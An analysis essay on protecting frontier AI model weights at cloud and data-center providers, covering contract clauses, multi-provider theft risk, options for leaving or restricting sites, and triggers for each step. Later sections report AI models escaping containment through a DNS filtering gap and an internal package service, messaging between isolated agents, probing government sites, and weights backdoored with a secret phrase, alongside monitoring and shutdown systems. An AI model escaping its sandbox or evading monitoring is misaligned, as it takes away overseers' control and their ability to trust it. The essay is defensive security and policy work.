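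An **upgrade duty** would oblige the provider to raise a hall's security within a set time after the AI company reports that a model has crossed a danger threshold. AI developers' safety frameworks contain such thresholds but don't bind the provider. The nearest precedent is the old AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, which let OpenAI's board decide that the company had reached AGI. That decision would have cut Microsoft off from later models. Letting one side take billions of dollars from the other was bound to cause conflict, and in October 2025 the companies gave the decision to an expert panel.

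An upgrade clause can avoid that fight if the AI company pays for the work. The two sides can list the jobs in advance, with a price and a deadline for each, and the provider can reserve the space and the suppliers. The AI company also doesn't have to explain why it wants the work. That matters when the provider sells rival models, because a request for SL5 work would reveal that the AI company has built a powerful model. A notice such as "carry out package B" discloses less, although any competitor could still infer the reason.

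Lenders will fight a full right of **exit** harder than any other clause. The EU act shows that large clouds can accept one, since it requires banks to be able to end a contract over proven weaknesses in how a provider protects data. A landlord with a single building and a large loan can't be as generous, but it might accept a smaller right, in which the rent falls while the hall is below standard and the tenant may leave only if the failure lasts. Hyperscalers can instead let the customer move its minimum spending to another of their sites. This costs them little if they have the space, and the customer keeps its weights out of the weak hall without paying twice.

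A buyer that can't get all seven terms should insist on the standard, the design approval and the upgrade duty, because they determine what gets built and what space the site keeps free. Audits and notice periods can wait until the next amendment, since a provider can start both within months.

### One provider or several

Anthropic buys computing from an unusually wide range of suppliers. Forkast lists separate arrangements with Amazon, Google, SpaceX, the chip maker AMD, Microsoft and a European company called Volta, and the filing adds Lambda and Nscale. PitchBook raised its score for Anthropic's independence in computing from 5.0 to 8.0 after the SpaceX deal became public, while noting that SpaceX was a rival. Anthropic has also written software that assigns work to different providers' chips, which makes it believable that the company could move a model if a provider refused its terms.

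Each additional provider that runs the model brings more copies of the weights and more technicians and administrators. Suppose a state has a 10% chance a year of stealing a model from one provider. With four providers and independent risks, each would need a risk of about 2.6% to keep the total at 10%. If competition between them only halved each provider's risk, to 5%, the total would rise to about 19%. Bargaining power would have to cut every provider's risk to roughly a quarter, and no evidence suggests an effect close to that size.

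Using several kinds of chips adds to the work of securing model weights. Anthropic's models run on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD, and each has its own way of protecting memory and proving what code it runs. The security team has to understand and test all of these protections, and the weights are only as secure as the weakest one. The software that spreads work across providers also needs guarding, because someone who took it over might be able to reach the weights at several providers.

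A developer with only one provider, as OpenAI had until 2024, avoids most of this but loses its bargaining power. A fire, a bankruptcy or a dispute with the provider could also leave the developer with nowhere to run its models.

The two aims conflict less if the company doesn't place its newest model everywhere it buys capacity. It can buy from many suppliers, keep the newest weights at the two that accept the full set of clauses, and use the rest for models that add little to what anyone can download. Anthropic's minimum spending commitments allow this in principle, since the public terms don't appear to specify which model must run. OpenAI has less freedom because its promise to ship first on Azure determines the first site for each new product.

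The main pressure against limiting the best model to certain providers is commercial. Customers want the newest model, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they can leave at any time while Anthropic has to keep paying for its computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, that power cost Anthropic about 58 cents of every dollar it earned. A sales team with unused capacity at four providers will want the best model on all of them, and the company will find it easier to refuse if it wrote the restriction into its own policies before the capacity arrived.

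## Leaving or restricting a site when a model becomes dangerous

Suppose an AI company tests its newest model in 2029 and concludes that a state will try hard to steal it, but the weights are in halls that reach only SL3. The company can limit what runs in those halls, rebuild one of them, leave, or shut the model down. The table lists its options from least to most expensive over several years, with a rough estimate of how long each takes.

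| Option | What it requires | Time | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the dangerous weights elsewhere and run weaker models at the site | Free space at a more secure site | Days, if the space exists | Scarce secure capacity, partners' copies |
| Harden one hall | A shell built with this in mind, and the landlord's consent | About six months if prepared, years if not | Unshielded walls, the provider's software |
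| Move the work to another provider | Chips, a contract and working software there | Weeks on the same kind of chip, months on another | Hardware-specific software, few free chips |
| End the contract | A right to leave, or a settlement | 90 days to several years | Minimum commitment |
| Stop the model for good and delete its weights | Control over every copy | Seconds to stop it, weeks to trace the copies | Lost revenue, partners' licenses |

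The fastest measure, at the bottom of the table, is to stop the model. In an emergency, a company would do that first and then look for the cheapest option that lets it start the model again.

### What the company still owes

As far as the published terms show, a minimum commitment requires an AI company to pay for a site but not to run any particular model there. If a data hall is not secure enough for a dangerous model, the company can therefore keep paying for the hall and use it for other work.

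Leaving Amazon could be expensive for Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110.0 billion there. If Anthropic spent that sum evenly over ten years, it would pay $11 billion a year and still owe $88 billion after two years. The remaining balance would probably be even larger, because spending is likely to grow as Amazon delivers more capacity. Leaving SpaceX would cost much less, about $9 billion for 90 days' notice at $3.1 billion a month.

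Restricting a site costs far less than leaving it. In a hypothetical case, a company pays a provider $11 billion a year, and its newest model uses 30% of that capacity. Moving the model to a more secure site that charges 50% more costs $4.95 billion a year. Weaker models fill the freed capacity but are worth only half as much to the company, so it recovers $1.65 billion, for a net cost of $3.3 billion a year. If the company left the provider altogether and still owed the contract minimum, replacing all of its capacity at the higher price would cost $16.5 billion a year.

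If a theft would cause $100 billion in harm, the $3.3 billion move would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 3.3 percentage points to be worth the cost. A company that expected to bear only $20 billion of that harm would need a cut of more than 16.5 points, so it would leave its model in the weakly secured hall in many cases where the public would want it moved.

For most companies, the main obstacle to moving is likely to be that no better site is available, even if they are willing to pay for one. If every data hall on the market reaches only SL3, moving the weights to another hall costs money and exposes them to new technicians without raising their security above SL3.

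### Keeping the weights elsewhere

If a more secure site has space, moving the weights there takes less than an hour over a fast link, or a day or two by courier on encrypted drives. Deleting them from the old site takes longer, because they may also be in backups, copies saved during training, versions adapted for particular customers and the memory of running machines.

Encryption makes leaving a site much easier if the company gives each site its own key. Destroying one site's key makes every encrypted copy there unreadable while the other sites keep working. Unencrypted copies, such as one an engineer saved for debugging, remain readable, so someone still has to search for them.

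The secure site will usually be smaller. If it has 10 MW of capacity and the old hall had 100 MW, the company can serve roughly a tenth of the requests. The company could raise the price, put customers in a queue or serve only vetted users. The old hall would run the previous model for everyone else. A small model trained on the dangerous one's answers may have learned some of the same abilities, so the company should be careful about counting it as a weaker model.

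A developer's plan to leave or restrict a site can fail if a partner holds its own licensed copy of the weights. Unless the license lets the developer recall that copy, the developer has to persuade or pay the partner to move it.

### Hardening one hall

Hardening only a small part of the site is often good value. Closing a 10 MW room for six months loses about $20 million in idle chip time, a tenth of the loss for a whole 100 MW hall. Even with the cost of the building work added, that is far less than the $3.3 billion in the earlier example, although the room could serve only a research team and a few customers.

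The weights can't stay in the room while builders are opening walls and carrying equipment in and out, because security is worse than usual during the work. Until the builders finish, the company has to move the model elsewhere or switch it off.

A company can improve a building's physical security within six months and still remain at SL2 or SL3 if the provider runs the hall from a shared control plane and the company hasn't already ordered a separate one.

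Stricter operation also uses computing power. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. In a hall of 35,000 chips shared by both, monitoring would take up the equivalent of nearly 6,000. OpenAI built this system to catch misbehaving models rather than spies, but a company with a dangerous model would want to monitor for both. OpenAI also moved its safety and alignment research into the hardened environments first. That is a sensible order when secure space is short, because the research might show how dangerous the model is.

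### Moving to another provider

A company that has signed a contract for chips may still have work to do before it can use them. An OpenAI job advertisement for a manager of outside computing capacity lists such work, including connecting the networks, getting the hardware to run the company's software and preparing the staff who will operate it.

Adapting the model to new hardware takes longest if the new provider uses a different kind of chip. Engineers tune a leading model's most frequent calculations for one chip design, and Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium need different low-level code from Nvidia's chips. The chips also round numbers slightly differently, so the company has to test the model again, including its safety filters. A company that already runs its models on several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, has done much of this work in advance. For others it would probably take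 months, though no public figures seem to exist for a leading model.

The best recent evidence on how fast customers can leave a site comes from Amazon's Gulf regions, which some customers left within days of the Iranian strikes of March 2026. The strikes came on a Sunday, and the ride-hailing company Careem was fully operational by Tuesday, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. A later Tech Newsday article, *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*, describes Careem's move to other Amazon regions as happening overnight. The news publisher EnterpriseAM was offline for more than a day before it switched to a backup, according to its own article, *Dubai’s data center outage exposes vulnerable region ecosystem*.

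Moving quickly didn't guarantee a safe destination. The software company Kong logged its move publicly in *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). It first reported errors on March 1 and had nearly all its services running in Bahrain about 40 hours later, but strikes had also damaged Amazon's buildings there. On April 2 Kong announced an outage of unknown length in Bahrain and encouraged customers to move to its regions in Europe, Australia, India or the United States. An AI company leaving a compromised data hall could make the same mistake by moving to whichever site has available chips.

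MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) shows that users of its database service had fewer choices the longer they waited. On March 2 the company listed moving to another region and waiting for repairs as equal options. By March 26 it was urging customers to move at once. By April 1, databases in Bahrain no longer worked and could not be moved, and there was no way to recover data stored only there. At the end of April, Amazon said repairs would take months and suspended billing for the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*.

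In September, Amazon stopped trying to recover some of the customer data lost in Iranian strikes on its data centers. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Amazon could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its operations in Bahrain were effectively offline. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that the data loss was permanent in both countries. Amazon says that a large number of customers now run their applications from other parts of the world, but gives no figure.

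AI companies should treat two days as the minimum time for a move. The customers who moved quickly had copies elsewhere and changed regions within Amazon, so they kept the same contract and mostly the same software. They also ran ordinary services, which need far less hardware than a leading model. A company that suddenly needs 35,000 AI chips will rarely find them idle in another region. Customers who published accounts of fast moves were probably also better prepared than most.

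The Gulf cases also show two problems with erasing weights. First, a customer that can't change its machines in a damaged region presumably can't wipe them either, and data that Amazon can't restore for its owner might still be on drives that someone could steal. Second, a migration can leave things behind. Two days after Kong declared its move nearly complete, it found that one component was still sending traffic to the failed region. An AI company could just as easily overlook a copy of its weights, which is a good reason to keep an up-to-date list of every place they have been.

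### Ending the contract

Ending the contract does little for security once the weights have been removed from the site. It mainly stops the payments, and the AI company loses its right to audit the site and read its logs. The company should therefore remove the weights, collect the logs and wipe the machines before it gives notice. If it gives notice first, a technician tempted to copy the weights will know how long they have to do it.

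A company without a right to leave can try to pay the provider to end the contract early. When AI chips are scarce, the provider can rent the hall to someone else and may accept much less than the remaining balance. But the same shortage makes it harder for the company to find another hall, so a settlement will probably be cheapest when moving is hardest. When chips are plentiful, the company can find another hall more easily, but the provider will demand the full balance.

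### Stopping or deleting the model

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an alarm went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A 10-gigabit-per-second link could have carried 11 terabytes out in that time, enough for five copies of a 2-terabyte weight file, although nothing suggests that this model tried to send its weights.

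OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, its second halt in three months. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to pause again as other problems emerge. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that OpenAI closed the gap with blocks at two independent layers.

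In November OpenAI published an overview of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*, in which isolated environments are the main protection during research. A companion article, *Control Room*, describes a central system that tracks the models running on OpenAI's research machines and stops their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay arises because each machine has to check that its work may continue and briefly stores the answer. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. Output also stops if Control Room itself fails, so an attacker can't keep a model running by disabling the system.

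This is good evidence that a company can stop running models almost at once. Anthropic also switched off two public models in June 2026, on the day the US government ordered it to restrict them. But switching off a model doesn't move or erase its stored weights, and a thief can copy them while the model is off. Control Room covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure, so it can't reach a partner's copy or a stolen one.

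The AI company can similarly cut off access to stored weights by having its key server refuse all new requests. It could also require its machines to renew their permission every few minutes and wipe their memory if renewal fails. A technician who had already taken control of a machine could block the wipe, so these measures work best before an attacker gains that control.

Deleting the model is more drastic. The company has to find every copy, including any that partners hold, and it loses the chance to study a model whose dangers it has only begun to understand. It could also still recreate the model from the training data and code, and a competitor may build a similarly capable model within a year. One alternative is to keep a single encrypted copy offline and split the key among several people, but the company would still have to guard that copy.

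Lost revenue is probably the greatest obstacle. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $2.7 billion a month, according to Zinner. If the newest model brought in half of that, and half of its customers left instead of using an older one, stopping it would cost about $0.7 billion a month. The company would still have to pay for the chips. OpenAI's September case was easier in this respect because the model was still in training and had no customers. TechSpot reports that OpenAI decided to abandon that training run and start a new one with improved alignment.

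### Who could force an exit

Few outsiders can order a company to remove its weights from a building. The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure both the model and its physical infrastructure, and lets the European Commission ask for fixes, restrict a model's sale or fine the developer. The Commission can't force an inspection of a data center in the United States, but a developer that wants European customers has a strong reason to cooperate. US export controls can reach weights held abroad or handled by foreign staff, but they don't directly address a poorly secured US data center staffed only by Americans.

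Regulators who restrict a site would also need a way to check compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras right away, but that most other methods need years of research. One of the more practical ideas is to cap the data that can pass between small groups of chips, for example groups of 128. Each group could still answer text requests but could not usefully join a large training run. Regulators could therefore enforce a ban on training at a site well before they could prove that it held no dangerous weights.

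Courts and regulators have dealt more with deleting models than with moving them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, it asked for the destruction of models trained on its articles. In 2025 a judge in the same litigation ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, so a company that wants to destroy a dangerous model during a lawsuit may need the court's permission.

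A data-center provider's bankruptcy could force an AI developer to leave a site at a bad time, because US law lets an insolvent company abandon many of its contracts. A developer that leases the building can usually stay, but one that buys cloud services is mostly left with a claim for money.

An insurer can put a 20-year lease at risk by refusing to renew a building's policy after a fire or an attack, because lenders normally require landlords to keep their buildings insured. Policies usually last a year, so this can happen long before the lease is due to end. Insurers have less reason to react to the theft of weights. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from some state-backed attacks. The AI company will therefore usually have to decide for itself whether to leave or restrict a site.

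### What leaving can't undo

If a company leaves a site because it suspects spies, they may already have copied its weights, and leaving won't undo the theft. If the logs can't rule out a theft, the company should tell the government and help likely victims prepare. For a model that is good at hacking, this could mean using the model to find and fix software flaws before the thief exploits them.

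Leaving does help against a listening device hidden in a wall, because the device stays behind, and this can make it worth abandoning an expensive building. The United States stopped work on its new Moscow embassy in 1985 after finding Soviet listening devices built into the structure. American workers eventually replaced the top floors, and the building did not open until 2000.

Other compromises move with the company. Servers shipped to the new site keep their firmware, and a bribed engineer may move with the team. Compromised software is the easiest to overlook. 日本時事新聞 reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got out through an internal service that supplied software packages to its research machines, and that they also used it to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated. If an attacker planted code in such a service, a company that used the same service to equip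 its new site would install that code there too. A careful company therefore rebuilds its software from reviewed source code, issues new keys and passwords, and uses servers that were never at the old site. This could add weeks to a move.

Someone who could write to the storage system might also have altered the weights so that the model misbehaves when it sees a secret phrase. The company can check for this by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the file at the end of training and later comparing it with the file's current fingerprint. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since then, but it can't reveal tampering during training.

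### Signs that should trigger each step

Companies should decide what would trigger restricting or leaving a site before they have a dangerous model, and name someone who can act on those triggers without asking the sales team. The evidence required for each step should depend on how easily the company can reverse it. Weak evidence is enough to stop a model for an hour, because a false alarm would do little harm, but leaving a provider for good needs much stronger evidence.

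| Sign | Step |
|---|---|
| Tests show a dangerous ability, or can't rule it out, and the site's ceiling is too low | Keep the weights elsewhere and run weaker models at the site |
| The company expects a dangerous model within a year, and one hall has shielding or space reserved | Harden that hall now |
| The provider refuses a test or misses the deadline for agreed security work, or a new law lets the host compel staff in secret | Move the work to another provider |
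| The provider hid an incident or can't fix a serious breach, and the site is no use even for weaker models | Remove the weights, then end the contract |
| Unexplained key requests, unknown hardware, unaccounted outgoing data, or a sudden loss of contact with the site | Stop the model and withhold its keys at once |
| No available site can protect the model, and the danger outweighs its uses | Delete it, or keep one encrypted copy offline |

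The company also needs a rule for alarms that nobody can explain quickly. OpenAI's rules from August 2026 gave staff 30 minutes to show that the most serious alerts were false, and otherwise expected them to pause the activity. Thirty minutes is too long for a suspected weight theft, because a fast link can copy a whole weight file out in that time. The system should cut the connection before people investigate, unless a hardware cap already keeps the possible loss small.

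The company could test the plan each year by withdrawing an ordinary model from one site without warning the local team, timing each step, and then having outsiders search the site for leftover copies.
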